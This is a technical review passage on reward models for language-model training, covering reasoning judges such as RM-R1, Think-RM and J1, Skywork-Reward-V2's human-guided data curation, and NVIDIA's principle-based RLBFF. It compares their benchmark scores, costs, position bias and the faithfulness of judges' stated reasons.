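Developers had already used reinforcement learning to train models such as DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains of reasoning, on problems whose answers a program can check. A preference pair can serve the same purpose, because its label records which answer is better. The developer treats the judge as the policy. The judge reads a prompt with two answers, writes its reasoning and ends with a choice, and a script compares the choice with the label:

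$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the choice matches the label,} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. With GRPO, the judge generates several judgments of each pair, and every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, so training favours all the reasoning in a judgment that reached a correct verdict. The judge learns nothing from a pair when all its verdicts agree, because every advantage is zero. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages as +1 and −1, since GRPO rescales them.

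The signal has a weakness that is mostly absent from ordinary mathematics problems. There are only two possible verdicts, so a guess is right half the time, and a correct guess earns the full reward even when the reasoning behind it is bad.

### RM-R1: rubrics for chat and solutions for mathematics

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 chat models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters in two stages. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate arguments that stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had written for the preferred answer in about 8,700 pairs. The second stage was reinforcement learning with the reward above, mostly on pairs from Skywork's public collection, plus pairs for code and mathematics. A second set of judges, built from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's reasoning, skipped the first stage.

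The judge follows a fixed prompt to classify each request as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights and compares the answers against the rubric. For reasoning tasks, which include mathematics and code, it solves the problem and then checks both answers against its solution.

In one of the chat examples, the user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It chose the second answer, matching the label, partly because the first listed "vision loss", which it classed as untypical. That objection is questionable, since damage to the retina is a known complication of the disease. A judge trained without the first stage preferred the first answer for its tidy list.

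The 32B model's RewardBench score rose from 85.8 to 89.5 with reinforcement learning alone, then to 90.1 with rubrics added, 90.8 with the sorting of requests and 91.4 with the imitation stage. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it accounted for about two thirds of the total gain.

They also trained the same model on the same data to output only the verdict. This version scored 90.9 on RewardBench, almost as high as the full method. Reasoning helped more on harder tests. The full method scored 79.1 on RM-Bench and 73.0 on RMB, a third collection of preference pairs, while the verdict-only version scored 75.4 and 65.9.

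The best 32B judge averaged 81.5 on the three benchmarks, ahead of INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the strongest scalar model in the comparison, at 78.8. The judge led only on RM-Bench, by 83.9 to 70.9. The scalar model led on RewardBench, by 95.1 to 90.9, and slightly on RMB. Chen and colleagues also trained separate versions of a 14B judge with reasoning limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, and average accuracy rose with the limit.

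### Think-RM: one long judgment against sixteen short ones

The comparison in *RM-R1* leaves open whether using the same number of tokens for voting would have helped as much. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with judges built on the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained on the same HelpSteer2-Preference pairs. For each pair, the reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote ten chains of reasoning. The researchers kept the longest one that reached the correct verdict and dropped the pair if none did, which left about 6,000 examples. They trained Llama to imitate these long chains, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

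The rival judges learned to write short critiques, one group by imitating the human annotators' written reasons and another by imitating short explanations by QwQ-32B. Each judge could also write 16 judgments and take a majority vote.

| Judge | RM-Bench (%) | Average tokens per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 68.3 | None |
| Short critique, human reasons | 67.8 | 102 |
| The same, 16 votes | 68.1 | 1,535 |
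| Short critique, QwQ reasons | 67.5 | 401 |
| The same, 16 votes | 68.6 | 6,341 |
| Think-RM, imitation only | 75.2 | 3,229 |
| Think-RM, with reinforcement learning | 75.1 | 1,799 |

Sixteen votes added at most about one point, while a single long chain of reasoning added at least seven and used fewer tokens than the most token-intensive vote. Reinforcement learning shortened the reasoning by 44%, but it isn't the source of Think-RM's advantage on this benchmark, since the version trained only by imitation was just as accurate.

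Think-RM's advantage over the voting judges was large in mathematics, where it scored 72.3 and they scored about 60, but only about one point in code. On HelpSteer3-Preference, a newer NVIDIA dataset of human preference pairs, Think-RM scored 73.3 and the best voting judge scored 72.2. Long reasoning helps most where the judge can work out which answer is correct.

Hong and colleagues also used the judges to train a policy, which requires turning choices between two answers into GRPO's advantages. They relied on the fact that, in a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, a score's distance from the group mean equals its average lead over all the scores in the group:

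$$r_i - \text{mean} = \frac{(r_i - r_1) + (r_i - r_2) + \dots + (r_i - r_G)}{G}.$$

The right-hand side contains only differences between pairs, so a pairwise judge can supply them directly without scoring any single answer. When the judge outputs only a choice, the method divides it by the length of the reasoning, assuming that long reasoning indicates a close decision.

On AlpacaEval 2, which compares chat answers with a baseline's, the policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 24.5% to 27.5% with the Bradley-Terry model and to about 32% with every judge that wrote out its reasoning, whether long or short. Think-RM's advantage over the short judges on RM-Bench therefore did not carry over to the policy. This may be because the training prompts came from HH-RLHF, where the long and short judges were about equally accurate.

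### Reward Reasoning Model, J1 and NVIDIA's 49B judge

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) leaves out the imitation stage. Its judges start from DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models and learn only from the +1 and −1 rewards, on up to 420,000 pairs. About 180,000 of those pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer to a checkable question, so a program could label them.

For comparison, the researchers trained a second judge on the same data to give its verdict without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning raised the score in RewardBench's Reasoning category from 90.9 to 98.3 but lowered it on Chat-Hard from 85.1 to 81.1. Reasoning raised the overall score from 90.4 to 91.2, and adding sixteen votes to the long reasoning raised it to 91.9.

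Training with such a judge takes a lot of compute. In one run, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judge compared each answer with four others chosen at random, which required 32 long judgments per prompt. A chess rating system then converted the wins and losses into rewards. The policy improved steadily on two tests of general knowledge and science, although the training used no reference answers.

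*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that Meta trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. For ordinary chat prompts, a language model wrote the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the request. The project's main concern was position bias, a judge's tendency to change its verdict when the two answers swap places. The 8B judge changed its verdict on 36.8% of the pairs in the part of PPE with checkable answers. Rewarding the judge only when its verdict was right in both orders reduced the figure to 28.7%.

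Position bias can't arise in a pointwise judge, which sees one answer at a time. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on the same pairs, rewarding it when it gave the better answer the higher score. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and gave both answers the same score on 9.4%. The pairwise judge with the stricter reward was right in both orders on 43.9% of pairs. Judgments stayed short, at about 500 tokens for the pairwise versions and 300 to 400 for the pointwise one. Sampling 32 judgments raised the 70B pairwise judge's overall PPE score from 69.6 to 70.4.

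*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) developed the pointwise idea further. Its judge writes several critiques of the chosen answer and several of the rejected one, each with a score. In one version, each judgment of the chosen answer earns a reward equal to the share of the rejected answer's scores that it beats. For example, a score of 7 against rejected scores of 4, 6, 7 and 8 earns 0.5. This reward is more fine-grained than marking a judgment right or wrong, and the trained judge needs only one critique per answer instead of one per pair.

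| Judge | Training pairs | Reasoning examples from | Output | RM-Bench, 7B or 8B version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 73,000 | o3 and Claude, or DeepSeek-R1 | Rubric or solution, then a choice | 72.4 |
| Reward Reasoning Model | Up to 420,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning, then a choice | 70.4 |
| J1 | 22,000 | None | Reasoning, then a choice or score | 73.4 |
| Think-RM | 6,000 | QwQ-32B | Long reasoning, then a choice | 75.1 |

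The first row's data count and the second row's RM-Bench score come from Song and colleagues. The judge with the fewest pairs scored highest, but the base models differ, and gaps of a few points between papers are unreliable. For example, *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.6 instead of 72.4 for the same 7B version of RM-R1. In J1's experiments, adding a penalty for wrong verdicts lowered the 8B judge's score on one small benchmark from 48.3 to 42.0. The penalty should make no difference under GRPO, so the drop suggests how much scores can vary by chance. RM-R1, Reward Reasoning Model and Think-RM have open weights.

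NVIDIA's reasoning judge from the same period, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-GenRM, has 49 billion parameters. It accompanies the dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which holds over 40,000 human preference samples, about four times as many as HelpSteer2. The dataset also covers areas HelpSteer2 left out, including code and languages other than English. Annotators marked how strongly they preferred an answer and wrote down their reasons. Song and colleagues trained their pointwise judge on about 21,000 of the dataset's pairs, after removing those with weak preferences or very long inputs.

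### Breadth, routing and specialist teachers

In 2026, researchers studied which kinds of extra reasoning are worth the added compute. Zhang and colleagues distinguish breadth (judging an answer by many criteria) from depth (checking a few criteria thoroughly). To produce broad examples, they sampled several critiques of a pair of answers, split each critique into criteria and judgments, and merged the lists. For deep examples, a model first solved the task, then used its solution to judge the answers on at most about three criteria. They trained 8B judges on 9,000 examples that were all broad, all deep, or a mix, with broad examples for matters of preference and deep ones for questions with a correct answer. They then trained the judges with reinforcement learning on another 21,000 pairs.

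| Training examples | Preference, before RL | Correctness, before RL | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critiques | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Both, matched to the task | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, training on broad critiques improved a judge's performance on preference but hurt it on correctness, and training on deep critiques did the reverse. After reinforcement learning, the deep judge had caught up on preference, but the broad judge still scored five points lower on correctness than one trained on ordinary critiques, since listing criteria is a poor substitute for solving the problem. The judge trained on both broad and deep critiques was best throughout, which supports RM-R1's decision to treat chat and reasoning tasks differently.

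Wu and colleagues save computation by skipping the reasoning on easy pairs. Their judge first gives a verdict in a single token, A or B, and the program computes

$$C = |p(A) - p(B)|,$$

the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts. A second measure tracks how much probability goes to words other than A and B. Long reasoning starts only if both measures fall below thresholds, which are the averages for training pairs that the judge got right.

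The 8B version averaged 77.6 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench with single-token verdicts, 84.2 with reasoning on every pair and 84.3 with routing. Routing used 22.5% fewer tokens than constant reasoning. The reduction was 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, so a developer whose policy produces hard cases should expect small savings. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model of the same size, averaged 83.2 without generating any text.

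A judge can also improve without writing more when it scores. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *RM-OPD* that training one judge across fields produces trade-offs. Adding mathematics data raised a 7B judge's mathematics score on RewardBench from 86.6 to 96.4 but lowered its safety score from 71.9 to 68.9. After they also added code and safety data, the safety score rose to 82.2 and the mathematics score fell to 92.6.

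Their remedy is to train three specialist judges separately and then use them to teach a fourth. The student writes a judgment, and the specialist for that field computes how probable it finds each token. The signal for a token $v$ is

$$a = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(v) - \log p_{\text{student}}(v).$$

If the student gave a word a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the signal is 0.69 and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −0.69. The student thus gets guidance on every token of its reasoning, whereas a reward for the verdict doesn't identify which steps were good. Su and colleagues report average scores 4.6% to 5.6% higher than ordinary mixed training across eight benchmarks and two families of base models, a relative gain that would be about four points on a baseline of 80. Training produces a single judge, so the three specialists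 aren't needed afterward.

### More verdicts and more answers

All of these methods use computation to judge a fixed set of answers. A system can also generate more answers for the judge to choose from, and people often call both approaches "inference-time scaling", though their risks differ. Collecting more verdicts reduces the judge's random error but not its bias, which has more chances to affect the choice when there are more answers.

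Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analysed the second case in a model simple enough to solve. The policy's answers to a question are numbers $y$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The true answer is $\mu_T$, but the judge favours answers close to some other value $\mu_R$:

$$r(y) = -(y - \mu_R)^2.$$

The system draws $k$ answers and, in the best-of-N case, keeps the one with the highest reward. The expected squared error of a single answer is $(m - \mu_T)^2 + s^2$. As $k$ grows, some answer will fall closer and closer to $\mu_R$, so the error approaches $(\mu_R - \mu_T)^2$, however good the policy is.

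Suppose the truth is 10, the policy's answers average 9 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's favourite value is 12.

| Answers drawn | Expected squared error of the chosen one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 |

At first the judge's bias helps because it moves the choice up from 9 towards the truth. After about five answers the choice overshoots, and with enough answers it is worse than taking the first one. Asking this judge for a thousand verdicts on each answer would not change the table, since it would still score 12 highest.

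With a perfect judge, more answers always help, and the error eventually falls in proportion to $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the number of answers. A system can reduce the harm from a flawed judge by not always taking the answer with the highest reward. Halder and Pehlevan let it pick at random with probabilities that favour higher rewards, and a temperature sets how strongly. At a low temperature, the system nearly always takes the top answer, so the judge's bias fully affects the choice. At a high temperature, it barely uses the judge. The best temperature lies in between and is lower for a better judge.

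They looked for the same pattern in real language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct judged the answers using a simple prompt. As the number of answers grew, the error fell to a minimum and then rose. With a specialised reward model that checks each step of a solution, the error fell almost continuously. The agreement is only qualitative, but it is a reason to establish how good the judge is before generating more answers.

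A related theory covers searches that score unfinished solutions and continue only the promising ones. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure a reward model by its Bellman error, the mismatch between its score for a partial solution and the average score of the possible next steps. They prove that if this error is of order $1/T$ for a solution of $T$ steps, the computation the search needs grows only polynomially with $T$. Without a reward model that accurate, it can grow exponentially.

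The limit depends on length because errors compound. An error of 1% per step grows to a factor of 2.7 over 100 steps, and an error of 10% grows to a factor of nearly 14,000. A reward model that is good enough for short solutions may therefore be useless for long ones.

### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

A judge's written critique could justify a choice that actually depends on something else, and position bias is evidence that this happens. J1's 8B judge reversed more than a third of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, even with random sampling turned off, so in those cases the order decided the verdict regardless of the merits the critique described.

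The 8B judge by Wu and colleagues scored 80.3 on RM-Bench when it answered immediately and 88.2 when it reasoned first, so reasoning must have changed at least about 8 verdicts in 100. This doesn't show that the stated reasons caused those changes, since writing any text gives the model more computation before it chooses.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, scored judges on their reasons as well as their choices. They used pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, where human annotators had explained their preferences, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning.

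In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. The human annotator also preferred the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors. A reward based only on the verdict would reinforce the judge's mistaken claim that both answers were correct.

The measure counts a critique as flawed if it misses the human's main point, which is strict because two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. Wang and colleagues checked the measure on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, and it agreed with 92% of the labels. When Gemini was asked directly whether a critique was correct, without a human critique for comparison, it agreed with only 73%. The cheaper GPT-5 mini agreed with 86% of the labels when it had the human critique and 49% when it did not.

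They then changed the training reward. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus if the judge's main points overlap enough with those in the human critique. Two judges with 7 and 8 billion parameters chose the better answer more often after this training than after training on verdicts alone. Better reasons therefore seem to lead to better verdicts, at least on further pairs from the same dataset. Human critiques are expensive to collect, so the researchers also trained a meta reward model, a second model that scores the judge's critiques, to predict the bonus for pairs that have only a label. Training with this model worked about as well as training with human critiques for every pair. They kept updating it during training because the judge's critiques changed as the judge learned.

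## July 2025: Skywork-Reward-V2 and the case for better data

Two months after the first long-reasoning judges came out, Skywork AI released scalar reward models that outscored the best of them without generating any text. The Skywork-Reward-V2 series has eight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The accompanying paper, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, attributes the weakness of earlier open reward models to their preference data. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. Several groups had changed the loss function of 27B models like Skywork's own without raising the average score across a wider set of benchmarks.

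### How Skywork selected 26 million pairs

The team built SynPref-40M, a collection of 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. To prevent contamination, the team removed pairs that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. A later, stricter check that also covered the answers found no further overlap.

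In the first stage, people and language models labeled about a million pairs of answers in eight rounds. For each pair, a language model described the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a user would want, and how to judge that case. Human annotators corrected these descriptions and picked the better answer. They could use search engines and chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves. Their labels formed a "gold" set for testing, while labels from language models formed a "silver" set for training.

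Each round began by training a reward model on the silver set and testing it on the gold set. The pipeline then searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those the model found difficult. If the model gave the human's choice a probability $p$, the number of similar pairs retrieved was

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5, \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

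Each pair that the model got wrong brought in eight new pairs. A pair it got right brought in four at $p = 0.6$ and one at $p = 0.95$, where the model was more confident. Several language models voted on the labels for the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

Fewer than 20 human annotators together labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which works out to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, the total would be about $8,000 to $80,000.

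The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human help. It used two reward models: the best one from the first stage and one trained only on human-verified pairs. The pipeline kept a pair if its original label agreed with the second model and with either the first model or the language-model judges. About 26 million pairs passed. For an experimental 8B model, the team reversed the labels of rejected pairs and trained on those too. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

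### What the ablations show

The team tested the parts of the method on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. A model trained with 12 million additional unselected pairs did no better than one trained on the small starting set alone. An 8B model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early version, outperformed the best earlier 70B model, so the size of the final dataset can't be the main reason for that result.

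| Training data after eight rounds of the first stage | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no selection | 72.2 |
| Selection by language models and a reward model only | 74.2 |
| Selection with human guidance | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 83.0 |

Reversing labels helped only with human guidance. Without it, adding the reversed pairs raised the score from 74.2 to just 74.5.

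The annotators' tools also mattered. In a smaller test, a reward model's score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 with labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers. It reached 72.1 when annotators also saw the written descriptions, and 74.2 with the full procedure, including search and chatbots. The first gain could be chance, since the three groups of pairs in this test already produced models whose scores differed by up to 0.6 points.

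These results favour human-guided labels over automatic ones, but only for the language models of that time. The team could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models on data at this scale.

### Scores against larger and generative models

The 8B Llama version averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, 12 points above INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the best earlier open reward model. The 1.7B version averaged 1.4 points higher than INF-ORM with about a fortieth of the parameters, although it scored lower on RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

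| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 71.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 78.7 | 72.9 | 75.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |

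The improvement was largest on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more polished style. INF-ORM got 54.0% of these comparisons right, and the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 got 86.5%.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini kept an advantage on JudgeBench, scoring 86.2 at its highest reasoning setting. It got every coding pair right, against 78.6% for the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, and led on logical reasoning, 89.8 to 75.5. The Skywork model led on knowledge, 76.6 to 67.5, and was slightly ahead on mathematics.

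*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) compares the design with newer judges. The paper's own method gives a language model a written evaluation procedure and tools.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B with an ordinary judging prompt | 81.1 | 89.8 | 80.8 |
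| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |

The gap between Skywork and RM-R1 needs careful interpretation. Chen, Jiang and colleagues took Skywork's three scores from Skywork's own results, so their comparison doesn't independently confirm those scores. They also copied RM-R1's 83.9 but ran the model themselves on the other two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 requires choosing the best of four answers, while RM-R1 was trained to choose between two. On JudgeBench, RM-R1 judged every pair in both orders and generally had to be right both times. Random guessing scores about 25% under that rule, rather than 50%, so RM-R1's 56.1 is further above chance than it looks.

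The scalar model's lead over generative judges had nearly disappeared by then. The Skywork model averaged 85.6 on the three benchmarks, while Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model with over three times as many parameters, averaged 83.9 with only a prompt. Skill-RM raised Qwen's average to 86.2.

### Different figures in October 2026

In October 2026, Nandakishore independently tested a Skywork 8B model in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, running it locally as a baseline for a study of another kind of judge.

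| Results | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork's, Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Nandakishore's, Skywork 8B | 97.6 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 76.4 |

The protocols differ. Nandakishore used 70% of each benchmark for evaluation and kept the rest for calibrating other judges. The RewardBench 2 figure leaves out the Ties category, where Skywork's model scored 81.2, below its average. It also weights all prompts equally, while the official score weights all categories equally. Weighting by prompt raises the result because the model's weakest category, precise instruction following, has few prompts.

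On JudgeBench, Skywork's 80.0 is likewise the plain average of four category scores, while the lower figure gives each pair equal weight. Nandakishore also limited inputs to 4,096 tokens, which cut text from about 6% of the JudgeBench pairs. The sample is small enough that another judge's 95% interval on the same pairs spans about nine points, so chance alone could produce much of the difference.

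The study calls its model only "Skywork-Reward-V2-8B", a name that fits three of the releases. It chose the model for its high rank on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, so the model was probably one of the two 8B Llama versions. The RM-Bench result, which uses the official averaging, is much closer to the standard version's 92.8 than to the experimental version's 96.0. If the study tested the standard version, its results broadly confirm Skywork's.

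### Equal data and equal base models

Skywork's results suggest that good labels matter more than written reasoning, but nobody has published a direct test that trains a scalar model and a generative one from the same base model on Skywork's data. Skywork's models were trained on 26 million pairs, about 60 times as many as Reward Reasoning Model and over 1,000 times as many as J1. When Hong and colleagues compared the formats using one small dataset and one base model, the reasoning judge scored about seven points higher than the Bradley-Terry model on RM-Bench. It is unclear whether that advantage would shrink with millions of pairs.

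The effect of better labels on a scalar model is clearer. The team trained a reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets, and none of these models averaged above 69.4 on the seven benchmarks. A model trained on all the datasets combined averaged 68.9.

Skywork's method also uses written judgment, because language models judged many of the training pairs. Skywork combined the language models it used for labelling into one voting judge, which averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks. The 8B Llama version nearly matched this in a single pass, but the voting judge was still well ahead on the correctness part of PPE (89.6 to 83.4) and on JudgeBench (87.8 to 80.0). Skywork's pipeline thus moves much of the compute-heavy judging from scoring to labelling, but loses some accuracy on questions with checkable answers.

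The base model also has a large effect. Trained on the same 26 million pairs, the 8B Llama version averaged 6.5 points more than the 8B Qwen3 version and led it by 10 points on RM-Bench. Comparisons with the reasoning judges therefore depend heavily on the base model. J1's 8B judge, built on Llama, scored 73.4 on RM-Bench, 19 points below Skywork's Llama version. The gap was smaller within the Qwen 2.5 family, where a 7B model trained on Skywork's data scored 79.6, about seven points above the 7B version of RM-R1.

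### Cost per score

Nandakishore timed the scalar Skywork model against Qwen3-8B, a generative judge of the same size, on one Apple M5 Max computer. Depending on the benchmark, the median time per preference item ranged from 230 to 558 milliseconds for the Skywork model and from 746 to 1,058 milliseconds for the generative judge. The Skywork model was only about two to three times as fast. But each trial had just 20 items, and the generative judge gave verdicts of at most 64 tokens without reasoning first.

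A long-reasoning judge would be much slower. On RM-Bench, the generative judge took 550 milliseconds longer than the Skywork model, or at least 8.6 milliseconds for each token it could write. At that rate, a judgment of 1,800 tokens, about Think-RM's average, would take 15 seconds or more, over 60 times the Skywork model's 0.23 seconds. The ratio would differ on a server that processes many requests at once, but the scalar model would still need far less computation.

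A generative judge can change its decision when the answers swap places. Qwen3-8B changed 21.9% of its decisions this way, while the Skywork model changed 0.2%. Running every comparison in both orders reveals these reversals but doubles the computation.

Skywork's approach has a large initial cost instead. The paper estimates a curation budget as

$$B \approx c_H N_H + c_S N_S + c_A N_A,$$

where the three terms are the price and number of human labels, guided language-model labels and automatic checks. It assumes prices of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01. A budget of $50,000 could then buy 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided labels and a million automatic checks. This leaves out the training itself, for which Skywork used 64 H800 GPUs. A developer who downloads the finished model avoids all of these costs.

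### Skywork's own reinforcement learning test

Benchmark scores had predicted reinforcement learning results poorly in experiments by Malik and colleagues, so Skywork's lead did not guarantee a better policy. The Skywork team tested this by training two policies with four of its own reward models. It averaged each policy's results on four chat benchmarks: two versions of Arena Hard, MT-Bench and WildBench.

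| Reward model | Its average on seven benchmarks | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen 2.5 7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork 8B, v0.2 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork 27B, v0.2 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Better reward models produced better policies in both cases. With the strongest reward model, each policy scored about a point higher than the model developer's official chat version. The Llama-based reward model also produced the best Qwen policy, so the difference in lineage did not cancel its advantage, unlike in the RewardBench 2 experiments.

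This result supports using benchmark accuracy as a guide, but the evidence is limited. All four reward models came from one company, and the training prompts came from Skywork's own preference pool, which may have favoured the new models. The test included no generative reward model, so it can't show which format trains a policy better. In a separate check on private data, people agreed with the 8B Llama version 81.2% of the time and with GPT-4o 74.3% of the time.

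### New criteria in words

A developer can't change the standards of a scalar reward model, even an accurate one, by describing new ones. A generative judge can follow an instruction to prefer short answers or to apply a hospital's rules on medical advice. A Bradley-Terry model has learned one general ranking, and changing it reliably requires collecting new preference pairs and retraining. The model card for *Skywork-Reward-V2* advises users to leave out system prompts, where such instructions usually go.

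Skywork's annotators used written criteria for each pair, but the reward model receives only the conversation and the answer, so it has to infer what made one answer better. In early experiments, the team mixed pairs with opposite preferences and found that the models tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. The paper gives no figures for this, but one would expect it when the input doesn't indicate whose preference applies.

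IF-RewardBench, a test of instruction following in which the requirements differ with every prompt, supports the same conclusion. It compares a judge's ranking of answers with the correct one, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the results collected by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, the 8B Llama version scored 0.133, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.411 with only a prompt. But RM-R1, which writes out its judgments, scored only 0.052, so doing so is not enough to make a model follow new requirements well.

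### Weights without the data

Skywork released the weights of all eight models. The four built on Qwen3 are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. The four built on Llama, including the strongest, are under Meta's Llama 3.1 or 3.2 community licences. The company recommends the standard 8B Llama version for most purposes and the experimental one only for research.

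In April 2026, the GitHub page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* linked to the eight models but not to the SynPref-40M dataset. Skywork had published the pairs used to train its 2024 models, but without the new pairs, outsiders can't train a generative judge on the same data to compare the two formats directly.

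## September 2025 to 2026: Principles and rubrics supplied from outside

Some generative judges, such as DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1, write their own criteria for each prompt. In 2025 several groups instead trained reward models that take the criteria as part of the input. The same model could then score answers for caution in a hospital and for humour in a game studio, while a Bradley-Terry model would need retraining. The idea is older, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, count Constitutional AI among the early efforts to make criteria explicit.

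### RLBFF: Yes-or-no judgments from written feedback

NVIDIA's version is Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback, or *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from the annotators' written comments in HelpSteer3, up to three for each answer. In one example, the annotator praises a corrected program but would have liked inline comments in the code. The researchers used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to convert such remarks into principles with verdicts, in this case "includes inline comments: no". The model also had to quote the words supporting each verdict, and the researchers discarded the 2.2% of principles whose quotation didn't match the feedback.

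They also removed "helpfulness", which is an overall judgment rather than a particular principle. They dropped the 13.8% of verdicts that read "partially" because the word could mean anything from 10% to 90%. The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one, with an embedding model matching near-synonyms such as "accuracy" and "correctness". This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 when the three annotators' versions are counted as one. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common of the 1,414 distinct principles. When three volunteers checked 126 samples, their majority verdict agreed with the extracted principle 88.9% of the time.

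Each training example holds a prompt, one answer, a principle and a "Yes" or "No". The trained model's reward for an answer is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

The reward is 0 when the probability of "Yes" is 0.50, 2.2 when it is 0.90, and 4.6 when it is 0.99. If the reward were only 1 or 0, a group of answers that all satisfied the principle would give GRPO no training signal. The logarithms distinguish an answer that probably satisfies the principle from one that almost certainly does. The model is also pointwise, so it has no position bias.

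The researchers trained two versions. The scalar version, built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, outputs its judgment as a single token in less than 0.1 seconds. The generative version, built on Qwen3-32B and trained with GRPO, writes out its reasoning before the judgment and takes more than 10 seconds. NVIDIA released the generative version in October 2025 as *Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM-Principle* (2025).

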